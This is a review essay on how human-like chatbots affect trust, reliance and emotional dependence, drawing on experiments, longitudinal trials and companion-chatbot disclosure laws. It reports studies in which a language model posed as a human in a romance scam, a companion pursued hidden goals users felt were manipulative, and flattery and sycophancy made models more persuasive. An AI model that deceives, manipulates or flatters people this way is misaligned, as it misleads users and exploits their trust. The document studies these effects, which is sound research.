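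Studies should report separately how many humans and how many machines the judge recognised, as shares of each group, because overall accuracy hid GPT-4o Audio's bias toward one answer. If the judge is meant to match people's ratings, studies should also compare its agreement with people to people's agreement with one another, using measures corrected for chance. A judge can hardly be expected to match human ratings of empathy closely when the human raters barely agree with one another, as in AnthroBench.

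A judge that makes mistakes can still give a useful average. Suppose, as an invented example, that it answers "human" for 80% of the conversations that people call human and for 40% of those that people call machine. It then answers "human" for 60% of a new chatbot's conversations. If s is the share that people would call human, then

0.60 = 0.80 × s + 0.40 × (1 − s)

so s = (0.60 − 0.40) / (0.80 − 0.40) = 50%. The correction makes random error larger, because dividing by 0.40 turns a two-point error in the judge's 60% into a five-point error in the estimate. It also assumes that the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes on the new chatbot as on the old ones. A new persona can break that assumption, so each new version needs a fresh sample of human verdicts.

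## Human-likeness and trust

Much of the concern about human-like chatbots is that people will trust them more than they should. Experiments on this seem to conflict, partly because researchers measure different things and call them all trust.

### What studies count as trust

*Stated trust*, which people report in a questionnaire, is the easiest kind of trust to measure. Some questionnaires separate trust in a chatbot's competence from emotional trust. *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025) measures trust in competence with "The advisor has good knowledge of the stock" and emotional trust with "I feel content about relying on this advisor for my decisions".

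The *trust game*, from economics, measures trust by how much money a player risks on a partner. The player starts with, say, 100 points that convert to cash and sends some to the partner. The experimenter triples whatever the player sends, and the partner decides how much to return. A player who sends 60 points keeps 40, and the partner gets 180. If the partner returns half, the player ends with 130 points, but if the partner returns nothing, the player has 40. Sending points pays off if the partner returns more than a third of what it received.

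Other studies measure *reliance*, meaning whether people follow a chatbot's advice. Researchers need to know the correct answers to identify overreliance (following wrong advice) and underreliance (rejecting correct advice).

People's stated preferences can differ from their behaviour. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants preferred an AI adviser to a human one, but they made similar donations whether they were advised by an AI, a human or no one. The AI and human advisers suggested almost the same amount, about £36 on average. If participants would have given roughly that much anyway, following the advice would have made no visible difference.

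### The case for expecting too much trust

*Why do we Trust Chatbots?* (2026) argues that people trust an industrial machine because they expect it to work correctly, but trust a chatbot partly because of how it talks. A chatbot gives advice in conversation, as a person would, so people may judge it by the shortcuts they use to judge each other. They may assume that someone who sounds knowledgeable is right, or that someone who writes fluently and kindly is competent.

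Human-like wording could cause misplaced trust if it makes a chatbot seem more human, and this leads people to trust it more even though it is no more accurate. This is plausible because developers can easily make a chatbot friendlier without making it more accurate. Testing it requires an experiment that changes the chatbot's manner but keeps its accuracy the same. A survey isn't enough, because people who already trust chatbots may also be quicker to see them as human.

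### An experiment with 2,400 people

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues ran such an experiment as a follow-up to their ten-country ratings. They recruited 400 people in each of six countries (Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States), told them they were talking to a language model, and gave each person one of four versions of GPT-4o.

The versions differed in design and sociability. The more human-like design had a name such as Alex, a human emoji, informal language, and replies that varied in speed and length, while the other had a robot emoji and a steady, neutral delivery. The sociable versions were warm and empathetic, asked follow-up questions, and adapted to the user's style, while the others kept to facts and the task.

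Both changes made the chatbot seem more human. The table shows the rise on a five-point scale, compared with the version that had neither:

| Version | Rise in rated human-likeness | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human-like design only | 0.204 | 0.070 to 0.339 |
| Sociability only | 0.181 | 0.045 to 0.317 |
| Both | 0.386 | 0.251 to 0.522 |

The two effects are additive, since their sum (0.204 + 0.181 = 0.385) nearly equals the combined effect of 0.386. The combined effect is about a third of a standard deviation, so a randomly chosen user of the most human-like version would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen user of the least human-like one about 59% of the time, counting ties as half.

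Participants then played the trust game with the AI, and the amount they sent hardly depended on the version. The average amounts sent to the most and least human-like versions differed by 0.002 standard deviations (Cohen's d), with a 95% interval of roughly −0.11 to 0.12. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues also ran equivalence tests, which check whether a difference is small enough to ignore, and ruled out effects as large as 0.20. Stated trust didn't rise significantly either.

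This is good evidence that human-likeness had little effect on trust in this game, but the game tests an unusual kind of trust. The researchers had told players that the AI's goal was to maximise its own points, so a player who believed this would expect to get nothing back. The result shows that a friendly manner didn't make people expect generosity from a self-interested machine. It might still have made them more willing to believe what the machine told them, about a medicine for example.

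Human-likeness did affect engagement, with a d of 0.25. The paper describes this effect as more messages in its text but as longer messages in its figure caption. Either could be partly due to the design, because the sociable chatbots asked more questions, which people tend to answer. The chatbots also wrote more, which may have encouraged users to do the same.

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that trust stayed the same because the human-like versions didn't seem more competent or intelligent. In their view, human-likeness raises trust only if people also think the system is capable and shares their goals. The experiment couldn't test this, because none of the versions was designed to be more competent than the others.

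### Brazil, Japan and the other countries

The most human-like version scored significantly higher for anthropomorphism in Brazil, Germany and the United States, but not in Egypt, India or Japan. These results don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that the human-like design "reliably increased anthropomorphism across all sampled countries".

The design may also have worked in the three countries without significant results, but with only about 100 users per version in each country, the study could easily have missed the effect. If the true effect were the same in all six countries, a comparison that small would detect it about 63% of the time, or in just under four countries on average, so three significant results are about what a uniform effect would produce.

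The same caution applies to the contrast between Brazil and Japan. In Brazil, human-like versions increased stated trust, engagement, willingness to use the AI again and the feeling that it would make a good friend. In Japan, stated trust, willingness to use it again and the sense of friendship fell. But the Japanese results come from the version with a human-like design and no added sociability, not from the most human-like one. The researchers compared three versions with the baseline on six outcomes in six countries, which makes 108 comparisons. If the design had no effect, about five of those would still be significant by chance. They call these analyses exploratory, and a larger study would have to confirm that the two countries react in opposite ways.

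The main results are also limited because the chats were short, typed and about everyday subjects. A null result from such chats is weak evidence about people seeking medical or financial advice. The study used only one model, from 2024, which is sociable by default. The researchers wrote an analysis plan in advance but, because of an upload problem, never formally registered it.

### Warmth, competence and advice

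Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, did find that a warmer chatbot gained more trust. They had 115 people chat with Gemini 2.0 about biology, history, healthy living or relationships. For half the participants, the chatbot varied in warmth and competence. For the others, it varied in cognitive empathy (working out what someone feels) and affective empathy (appearing to share the feeling). The table shows the change on seven-point scales from the lowest level of each trait to the highest:

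| Trait | Human-likeness | Stated trust |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | +1.31 | +0.60 |
| Competence | No significant effect | +2.31 |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.37 | +0.50 |
| Affective empathy | +0.49 | No significant effect |

Competence raised trust almost four times as much as warmth did, but it did not make the chatbot seem significantly more human. Affective empathy made the chatbot seem more human without raising trust, which fits the result of the trust game.

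In Kadambi and colleagues' experiment, almost all of the effect of warmth on trust came from raising warmth from the lowest level to the middle one. Ordinary chatbots may already be past that point, so an experiment that starts with a deliberately cold chatbot can find an effect that one starting with a normal chatbot would miss. Kadambi and colleagues' participants also each tried nine versions, which made the differences easy to notice, while Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' participants saw only one.

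People's stated trust in a chatbot doesn't show whether they act on its bad advice. To test this, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, asked 199 people six difficult factual questions. A chatbot suggested an answer to each, and half its answers were wrong. Some participants saw neutral answers, while others saw the same information with "Amazing question!" at the start, emojis and a friendly closing offer. Everyone could check the answers online.

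When the chatbot was wrong, the warm version roughly doubled the odds that a participant would agree with it (p = .030). Someone with an even chance of accepting the neutral chatbot's mistake would accept the warm one's about 67% of the time (95% interval: 52% to 80%). The estimated effect was almost the same when the chatbot was right, but it narrowly missed significance. Warmth seems to have made people more likely to agree in general, rather than worse at spotting errors. It had no significant effect on accuracy or on how often people checked. Checking was largely a matter of habit, as 82 participants looked at ordinary websites for every question and 63 never did.

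The same team got a different result in a second experiment. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) gave 407 people in the UK a fictional plan for flood barriers and an expert recommendation to set aside money for its risks. An assistant based on GPT-5.4 then argued that the experts were exaggerating. The assistant was either warm or neutral, and it either did or didn't tailor its explanations to the participant's job and hobbies.

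The plain, neutral assistant was the most persuasive. Warmth alone reduced the shift in people's confidence in the experts by about seven points out of 100. The assistant that was both warm and tailored did about as well as the plain one. Warmth had no detectable effect on trust or on the final decision. In every condition, 54% to 60% of those who had approved the experts' budget rejected it after the conversation. The study had no group that reconsidered the budget without an assistant, so it is unclear how many would have changed their minds anyway.

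Participants in both experiments knew little about what they were deciding, so lack of knowledge can't explain the difference. The researchers suggest that the stakes in the flood scenario may have been too low for uncertainty to matter. The difference could also be due to chance, since the quiz result is only moderately strong. Together, the two studies are weak evidence that a warm manner increases reliance.

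The financial-adviser experiment has a similar weakness. Its 31 participants reported more emotional trust in an extroverted adviser than in a conscientious one, although the extroverted adviser seemed to give worse guidance. After talking to the extroverted adviser, participants ranked stocks with an average correlation of 0.12 to an expert's ranking, compared with 0.26 after the conscientious one. But each person ranked only four stocks. With a group this size, the average would typically vary by about 0.10 if everyone ranked at random, so the gap could easily be chance.

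*From Fixed to Flexible* (2026) also reports higher trust after people used a chatbot they described as warm and attentive. But a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of warmth from the effect of using a chatbot that works.

### Following an adviser that is always wrong

People can rely too much on a chatbot for reasons other than its manner. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss five questions with a language model, on subjects such as physics and probability. The model argued for the correct answer in the first four conversations with some participants, and always argued for the wrong answer with others. The researchers then recorded how often the model persuaded people in the fifth conversation.

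When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the helpful model persuaded them 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without this feedback, the helpful model persuaded them 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%. Participants did not learn from the conversations alone that the unhelpful model was always wrong.

In another of their experiments, participants followed language models 83% of the time and human advisers 65%. If seeming human were the main source of trust, the human advisers should have done better. The models may have argued more fluently, or people may have assumed that a computer would know the answer. Flattery was the strategy most closely linked to success. It could also help explain the quiz result, since "Amazing question!" is praise as well as warmth. An experiment that varied praise and human-like wording separately could test this.

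### Do people want human-like chatbots?

In Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' first study, 76.2% of participants said they would prefer a more human-like chatbot than the one they had just used. But in the preference data that Cheng and colleagues examined, the answers people chose had a slightly less human-like tone than the ones they rejected.

These results conflict less than they seem to because the questions were different. After a casual chat, the 76.2% were imagining a future chatbot and could interpret "humanlike" however they liked. Many judged human-likeness by how well the chatbot conversed, whereas Cheng and colleagues' measure scores only wording. A user could want a chatbot that grasps the point immediately, as a good colleague would, and still dislike one that says how happy it is to help.

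The situations also differed, and warmth is more welcome in a chat about favourite foods than in an answer about computer code. The survey question itself may have encouraged agreement, since "more humanlike" sounds like an improvement and respondents gave up nothing by choosing it. People's choices between real answers are better evidence of what they like in practice, though a fair test would ask the same people both questions and use pairs of answers that differed only in tone.

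### Finding out that a partner is a machine

Participants in most of these trust experiments knew they were dealing with AI. Someone who mistakes a chatbot for a person and later finds out learns both that the partner is a machine and that someone has deceived them, and either could reduce trust.

The closest evidence comes from *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams in which participants exchanged messages for a week with a human and with a language model posing as one. By the end, they trusted the model more, and 46% complied with its request, a higher share than complied with the human's. Yet when the researchers asked afterwards, participants were good at identifying which partner was the machine.

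They may have suspected this during the week and trusted it anyway, or they may have thought about it only when asked. If they thought about it only when asked, the high trust scores measure how they felt before the discovery. The study doesn't show how much trust remained afterwards.

A month-long study suggests that a chatbot's hidden intentions can matter even when users know they are talking to an AI. Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026), in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, gave 22 adults a companion called Day, which they knew was an AI. The researchers later revealed the goals and strategies Day had been following in the conversations. Some participants felt empowered by this, while others were disenchanted and felt that Day had been manipulating them.

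How people react to learning that a partner is a machine probably depends on why they trusted it. Someone who confided in a partner because it seemed to have had similar experiences loses that reason for trust, while someone who wanted help with a physics problem may not care. Jones and colleagues' results suggest that some people would trust a machine's answer more. To measure this, researchers could let people get to know a partner, tell a randomly chosen half that it is a machine, and record stated trust and reliance before and after. A third group that knew from the start would help separate the reaction to a machine from the reaction to being deceived.

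### When the law requires a notice

Some disclosure requirements depend on whether people are likely to mistake a chatbot for a human. California's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (2025), requires a "clear and conspicuous notification" that a companion chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person using it "would be misled to believe that the person is interacting with a human". The law firm ZwillGen compares this rule with requirements in Colorado, Utah, Maine and the European Union. New York already had a companion chatbot law, but according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, California's was the first to include protections specifically for minors.

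The law covers systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several interactions. It excludes bots used only for customer service, and some video-game characters and voice assistants. A covered system doesn't have to give adults a notice if a reasonable person wouldn't mistake it for a human. This can be true of an app that plainly presents itself as an AI companion, even if it sounds very human and its users love it.

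A Turing test could provide evidence about whether a chatbot would mislead a reasonable person, but it wouldn't settle the question. The law doesn't specify a win rate or conversation length, and an interrogator looking for a machine is more suspicious than an ordinary user. A better test would use the real app, including its name, advertising and opening screen, and ask new users what they thought they were talking to. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, so courts may eventually have to decide what counts as misleading.

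If an operator knows that a user is a minor, SB 243 requires it to say that the chatbot is an AI, whether or not the user mistakes it for a human. The operator must repeat this at least every three hours during continuing use, with a reminder to take a break. A newer law, described in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), removes these provisions and introduces broader ones from July 2027. Operators that allow children to use their chatbots will have to repeat the notice periodically during long conversations. They must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from telling a child that it is human, conscious or capable of emotion.

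Telling people that a chatbot is artificial doesn't tell them how far to trust its answers. The participants in Yazan and colleagues' quiz knew they were using a chatbot, and some still accepted its mistakes. Warnings about errors address trust more directly. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), such warnings made people about 0.29 standard deviations less comfortable relying on a language model instead of a traditional search for medical questions. For emotional companionship, people preferred the language model whichever warning they saw.

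## Human-likeness and dependence on companion chatbots

Emotional dependence takes weeks or months to develop, so the short chats in most trust experiments can't measure it. In 2025, three research teams published randomised trials that followed chatbot users for three to four weeks. Everyone in these trials knew they were talking to a machine, so any attachment they formed can't be explained by the chatbot passing as human.

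### How researchers measure dependence

No single measure covers both the reliance on a chatbot and the difficulty of cutting down, so researchers use several:

| Measure | What it records | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence scale | How far users feel they need the chatbot and are distressed without it | Most people score close to the minimum |
| Distress at separation | How sad users feel when their conversations end | Someone can be sad about an ending and still cope easily |
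| Intention to continue | How likely users think they are to seek AI companionship in future | People don't always do what they intend |
| Time and continued use | Minutes per day, or whether people carry on after a study | Frequent use can be a harmless habit |
| Conversation logs | Messages in which users ask for comfort or say they need nobody else | Logs don't show the rest of a user's life |

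*How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds three signs from research on addiction: salience (the chatbot dominates the user's thoughts and behaviour), tolerance (the user needs more of it to get the same effect) and withdrawal (the user feels bad when they stop or cut down). Withdrawal is the closest of the three to finding it hard to cut down.

The choice of measure strongly affects how common dependence appears. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, looked for 14 behaviours related to overreliance in 114 conversations donated by users of Replika and Character.AI. They found at least one in 72 conversations, or 63%. The most common behaviour, in 58 of those 72, was treating the chatbot as a genuine companion, for instance by asking about its "life as a spy". Users sought comfort from the chatbot in 16 conversations, showed no need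 to talk to other people in five, and returned compulsively in one.

Five conversations contained 61% of the messages with such behaviours, so a few users account for most of them. Nguyen and colleagues recorded harm separately and found it in 10.5% of conversations. They stress that no single behaviour establishes dependence.

A count like this would be a poor test of whether anthropomorphism leads to dependence. Treating a chatbot as a companion with experiences of its own is already a form of anthropomorphism, so the count would be related to anthropomorphism by definition.

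### From cues to dependence

Researchers often explain dependence as a chain in which a chatbot shows human-like cues, the user attributes human qualities to it and becomes attached, and the attachment grows into dependence. Suppose a chatbot writes, "I missed you today." The user starts to think of it as someone who waits for them, grows fond of it, and after some months feels uneasy on evenings without it.

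The first link has good experimental support from the trials by Ibrahim and colleagues and by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues.

But users' impressions of a chatbot also depend partly on their past experience. Hwang and colleagues had 110 people who already used AI companions talk to a generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. From the third week, participants' views of the chatbot became more like their views of their own companions. This could mean that people come to relate to any chatbot they get to know in the way they are used to, though some of the similarity may come from participants who rate everything highly.

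The later links are harder to test because researchers can't randomly choose who becomes attached to a chatbot, only which chatbot each person gets.

### Steering a model towards relationships

The largest trials used a *steering vector*, a set of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal calculations to shift its behaviour in a chosen direction. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, trained one for relationship-seeking and applied it to Llama 3.1 at five strengths, from −1 to +1. The model behaved as usual at zero and was cold and formal at negative strengths. At positive strengths it was warm, claimed to have had experiences, and expressed emotions and an interest in getting closer to the user. Users couldn't easily override the vector by asking the chatbot to behave differently,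 as they often can with a persona prompt.

In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults signed up to chat for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each person a strength, either personal or political topics, and a model with or without memory of earlier conversations. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had a single session and, about a month later, answered more questions.

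The table shows effects from the four-week trial in points on a scale from 0 to 100. "Warm" covers the positive strengths and "cold" the negative ones.

| Outcome | Warm compared with cold | Personal topics compared with political ones |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 | No significant effect |
| Likeable | +5.4 | +2.1 |
| Helpful | No significant effect | −4.3 |
| User feels understood | +10.3 | +3.5 |
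| Reliance | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Comfort with sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| Interest in future AI companionship | +5.8 | +7.5 |
| Seems more like a friend than a tool | +14.5 | +5.7 |

Warm versions also made people about six points sadder when the week's conversations ended. A friendlier manner therefore increased attachment, at least by users' own account. This is the best evidence that a chatbot's behaviour can move people towards dependence.

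The topic affected reliance more than the manner did, but the questions partly explain this. One was whether users wished they could talk to the AI about "problems or decisions" between sessions. People who had discussed their careers or relationships would naturally agree more than those who had debated UK policy.

### Liking less, wanting more

Kirk and colleagues especially wanted to know whether people would come to want the chatbot more while liking it less, as happens in addiction. In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points.

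Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session, or about three points over the month. Ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19 per session, or nearly four points. More than half of the narrowing of the gap therefore came from people getting used to the cold versions, and the rest came from people tiring of the warm ones.

End-of-week sadness rose by an average of 1.9 points a week across all versions, and somewhat faster for the warm ones. Most of this rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access. They may have become more attached by then, or they may just have found losing access sadder than the end of an ordinary week. Participants felt less understood as the month went on, especially by the warm versions.

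Kirk and colleagues found that liking fell while sadness rose in 23% of participants, a profile they call "decoupled dependency". They estimate that one additional person would show this profile for every 23 who used a warm version of the chatbot instead of a cold one. If the warm version also discussed personal topics, the estimate is one for every 11.

The 23% is not a rate of dependence, because the classification uses only the direction of each change. A tiny fall in liking and a tiny rise in sadness are enough to fit the profile. Since sadness tended to rise for everyone in the last week, many people who grew slightly bored would have fitted it.

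As a behavioural measure, the researchers also told participants that the servers would shut down and offered them a chance to say goodbye to the AI, which took extra time but earned no extra pay. Overall, 44% accepted, and people who had used warm versions were not significantly more likely to do so than those who had used cold ones. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 16% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions.

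### More warmth is not always more attachment

Attachment, enjoyment and interest in future companionship peaked at a strength of about +0.5 and were lower at +1. Kirk and colleagues suggest that excessive emotion and claims of lived experience put people off. They tested only five strengths, so the peak's exact position is uncertain. They estimate that the median model released in 2025 behaved like Llama at a strength of 0.28, so ordinary chatbots may already be fairly close to the peak.

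The trial doesn't show which of the warm behaviours caused the attachment, because the vector changed them all together. It also changed how readily the model agreed with users. In a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, the score rose from 37% at a strength of −1.5 to 89% at +1.5. The trials used a narrower range of strengths, but sycophancy could still account for some of the apparent effect of human-likeness.

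Four weeks with a warm version had at most a very small effect on people's average health. The difference from the cold versions was 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health (95% interval: −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 for social health (−0.02 to 0.10). These averages don't rule out harm to a few vulnerable people, or to people who talk to a companion for hours a day.

### A companion chatbot or a word game

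A smaller trial, Guingrich and Graziano's *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), assigned 183 people to either chat with Replika, a companion chatbot, or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day. Among the 155 people who finished the 21 days, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how they thought the activity had affected their relationships. But with fewer than 80 people in each group, the trial would often have missed a difference smaller than about 0.45 standard deviations.

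After one and two weeks, the chatbot group expressed a stronger desire for company than the word-game group, at about 1.9 versus 1.5 on a five-point scale. By day 21 the difference was no longer significant. Guingrich and Graziano interpret the earlier difference as a desire to connect with other people. But participants reported only whether they wanted company, support or someone to talk to, and some may have had Replika in mind.

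Four weeks after the trial, 14 of the 65 people in the chatbot group who replied had kept using Replika (22%), while 40 of 65 had kept playing the games (62%). Using a companion chatbot for ten minutes a day evidently doesn't lead most people to keep using it. People who seek out a companion chatbot themselves may react differently, and word games with a new puzzle every day are a demanding comparison.

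### Why mediation is weaker than randomisation

Guingrich and Graziano then looked for differences within the chatbot group. People who had wanted company more on the first day anthropomorphised Replika more, and those who anthropomorphised it more reported a greater effect on their social lives. The researchers tested this with a *mediation analysis*, which estimates how much of the association between two things passes through a third. The two links had coefficients of 0.54 and 0.30, so

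association through anthropomorphism = 0.54 × 0.30 = 0.16

which is a little over half of the total association of 0.29.

The calculation treats both links as causal, but the experiment can't establish that both are. Participants were randomly assigned to use Replika or play a word game, so the two groups should have been alike in every other way, including ways nobody measured. But how human-like participants found Replika was not randomly assigned. An enthusiastic participant might rate it as both more alive and more helpful without one opinion causing the other. Someone who found it helpful might also start to credit it with feelings, which would reverse the second link.

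Members of the word-game group rated how conscious and human-like their games were, and those who gave higher ratings again reported a greater social effect. The coefficient was 0.31, compared with 0.30 for Replika. This is more likely to be because some people give stronger answers to all such questions than because seeing a crossword as conscious changes how they get on with their families. The same tendency could explain the second link for Replika.

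The study did not measure dependence as an outcome either. Participants rated how harmful or helpful the activity had been for their social interactions and relationships. Those who anthropomorphised Replika more tended to rate it as more helpful, but their scores on an 18-question scale of social health were no different.

### Changing what people believe about the chatbot

A better test of the second link would change people's beliefs about how human a chatbot is without changing the chatbot. Banks and Li (2026), in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, tried this with 46 people who each chatted for 15 minutes with Jackie, a Replika character. Beforehand, half read that Jackie was a program without mind or emotion, and the other half read that Jackie could think and feel.

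People who had read that Jackie had a mind saw more potential for a bond with it (p = .04). Banks and Li report a difference of 0.42 points on a seven-point scale, though their other statistics imply about 0.8. Both groups were sceptical, with averages below the midpoint. The description did not significantly affect whether people thought Jackie could enrich their lives.

This supports the second link, but only weakly. Participants' descriptions of Jackie after the chat showed no clear sign that the text had changed their beliefs. The text about a thinking Jackie also described "a warm personality that naturally offers meaningful social connections", so some participants may have repeated what they had read. And a first impression after 15 minutes is very different from dependence.

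### Text and voice

OpenAI has acknowledged that its chatbot's human-like voice could encourage emotional attachment in some users, according to the review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026). In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a human-like voice creates more dependence than text. They studied 981 people who used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive, engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice.

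People who used either voice scored lower on dependence than people who used text. On a scale from 1 to 5, the difference was 0.07 for the neutral voice and 0.11 for the engaging voice. These differences are small, at most about 0.15 standard deviations.

Fang and colleagues' comparison of text and voice chatbots may also be misleading, because they adjusted for how much time people spent with the chatbot, and the version people used affected that time. People spent an average of 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.4 with text. Someone who used text for six minutes a day was therefore keener than most text users, while someone who used the engaging voice for that long was about average. Comparing them could make text look worse even if it caused no extra dependence.

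The text version was ordinary ChatGPT, and an average of 47% of its messages were empathetic, compared with 43% for the engaging voice and 29% for the neutral one, so text wasn't simply the less human-like option either. The trial is better evidence about the two voices. Participants perceived the engaging voice as more empathetic and happier than the neutral one, but it didn't lead to more dependence.

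In Fang and colleagues' study, people given personal topics scored slightly lower on dependence than people who could choose their topics. In the steering-vector trial, personal topics increased reliance compared with political debate. The two results aren't directly opposed, because the comparison groups differ. Fang and colleagues also gave people a new personal question each day, which may have felt more like an exercise than like confiding in a friend.

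Few participants became at all dependent on ChatGPT. The average dependence score after the first week was 1.45 out of 5, and average use barely exceeded the five minutes a day the researchers asked for.

### Heavy use and well-being

In all versions of the ChatGPT trial, people who talked to it longer reported more dependence, more loneliness and less contact with other people at the end. This doesn't establish that chatbots make people lonely, because participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum, and people who were becoming lonelier may have chosen to talk more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. A trial that randomly assigned people to talk for five minutes or an hour a day would be more informative, but an ethics committee might not allow it.

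Dependence was also higher among people who trusted the chatbot more, saw it as a friend, or believed that it shared their emotions. Fang and colleagues measured these perceptions at the end of the study, together with dependence, so the perceptions may be results of dependence as much as causes.

The longest study, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again after about 12 months. By then, 108 had stopped using it. Those who had made it a bigger part of their daily lives at the start were more likely to have continued. Neither using it mainly for companionship nor confiding in it significantly predicted continued use, which suggests that habit may matter as much as intimacy.

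At follow-up, people who were more involved with their chatbots spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues conclude that the results fit the idea that chatbots displace human contact. But this is another mediation analysis, and the second survey measured all three at the same time. Someone who lost touch with friends during the year might have turned to Character.AI as a result. The estimated effect through human contact was only about 0.02 standard deviations of well-being per standard deviation of chatbot use.

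### Attachment without believing in a mind

Even very close relationships with a chatbot don't seem to require a belief that it has feelings. Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, used survey answers from 467 people who talk to AI for social purposes and sorted them into five groups. The table gives each group's average on scales from 1 to 7:

| Group | Share of users | Bond with the AI | Belief that it can feel | Loneliness |
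|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest | 6.5% | 6.69 | 3.94 | 2.63 |
| Close but casual | 35.9% | 5.46 | 3.36 | 3.39 |
| Neutral | 22.2% | 4.28 | 3.43 | 3.92 |
| Disengaged | 27.2% | 2.87 | 1.69 | 3.40 |
| Most distant | 8.3% | 1.57 | 1.13 | 4.05 |

The closest group rated their bond near the top of the scale but were, on average, undecided about whether the AI could feel. The "close but casual" users had a stronger bond than the neutral users but were no more likely to believe the AI had feelings. Overall, belief and closeness still tended to go together, since the two least attached groups believed in the AI's feelings least.

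An average of 3.94 could also come from a mix of firm believers and firm sceptics, and the group closest to their chatbots had only about 30 members. That group was the least lonely, so closeness to a chatbot and loneliness don't always go together. Sahandi and Banks didn't measure dependence, and people can have a close bond with a chatbot without depending on it.

Some users feel responsible for a chatbot, whatever they believe about it. Linnea Laestadius and colleagues analysed 582 posts about mental health from a Reddit forum for Replika users, in a study whose title describes the chatbot as "too human and not human enough". Replika can seem too human when users feel they must look after it. Fang and colleagues describe earlier findings that dependent users often saw Replika as having needs and emotions they had to address. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* points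 out that the Reddit posts show what form dependence can take, but not how common it is or whether Replika caused it.

A chatbot can also disappoint someone by not being human enough. One person in the donated conversations told Replika about a spouse's infidelity, and it replied by asking the user's name. The user angrily demanded that it "pretend [to be] human for once", which shows that the user knew Replika wasn't human but still wanted it to respond as a person would.

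A chatbot does not have to pass as human for users to become dependent on it. Some users could find a chatbot hard to give up even if every interrogator immediately identified it as a machine.

### Warmth, memory, availability and traces

Among the features that might encourage dependence, warmth has the best evidence because the steering-vector trial varied it at random. But "warmth" in that trial also included humour, claims of experience and probably more flattery.

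In the same trial, the model's memory of earlier conversations had almost no effect on attachment. People did notice it, rating the model's memory at 84 out of 100, compared with 33 when it had none. One reason for the small effect may be that warm versions seemed to know the user even without memory, as people rated them 13 points more personalised than the cold ones. Four weeks may also be too short to see an effect, since a companion that remembers several years of someone's life would be harder to replace.

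Availability is a plausible cause of dependence, but it is largely untested. Hwang and colleagues point out that a companion is there at any hour, costs little or nothing, and never seems annoyed or judgemental. Availability alone can't be enough, because most people in the word-game trial stopped using Replika when they could have continued. It may matter more for people who are already attached. The steering-vector trial couldn't test this, since participants had one short session each weekday and couldn't use the model at other times.

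A limited search found no study that links a trace count, or a human-likeness score such as HAL's, to users' dependence. The nearest equivalent is a relationship-seeking score. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate replies from 100 models and from their steered versions of Llama on this trait, from 1 to 10. They also had people rate the steered versions on six scales, including one from robot-like to human-like, but averaged all six into a single number.

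A feature that makes a reply more relationship-seeking can also be a trace. The stock sympathy in reply A is a trace, but it would probably raise a relationship-seeking score, and a user who wants comfort might not care that it is typical of a chatbot.

An experiment could separate the two by giving people one of four chatbots: warm with traces, warm without them, cold with traces or cold without them. Suppose sadness at separation has a standard deviation of 30 points and the researchers want to detect a six-point effect, like that of warmth in the steering-vector trial. They would need

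2 × (2.8 × 30 / 6)² = 392

people with traces and as many without, for an 80% chance of success. The same 784 people could also serve to test warmth. After four weeks, the researchers could ask everyone to go a week without the chatbot and record who managed it. That would measure the difficulty of cutting down more directly than a question about sadness.
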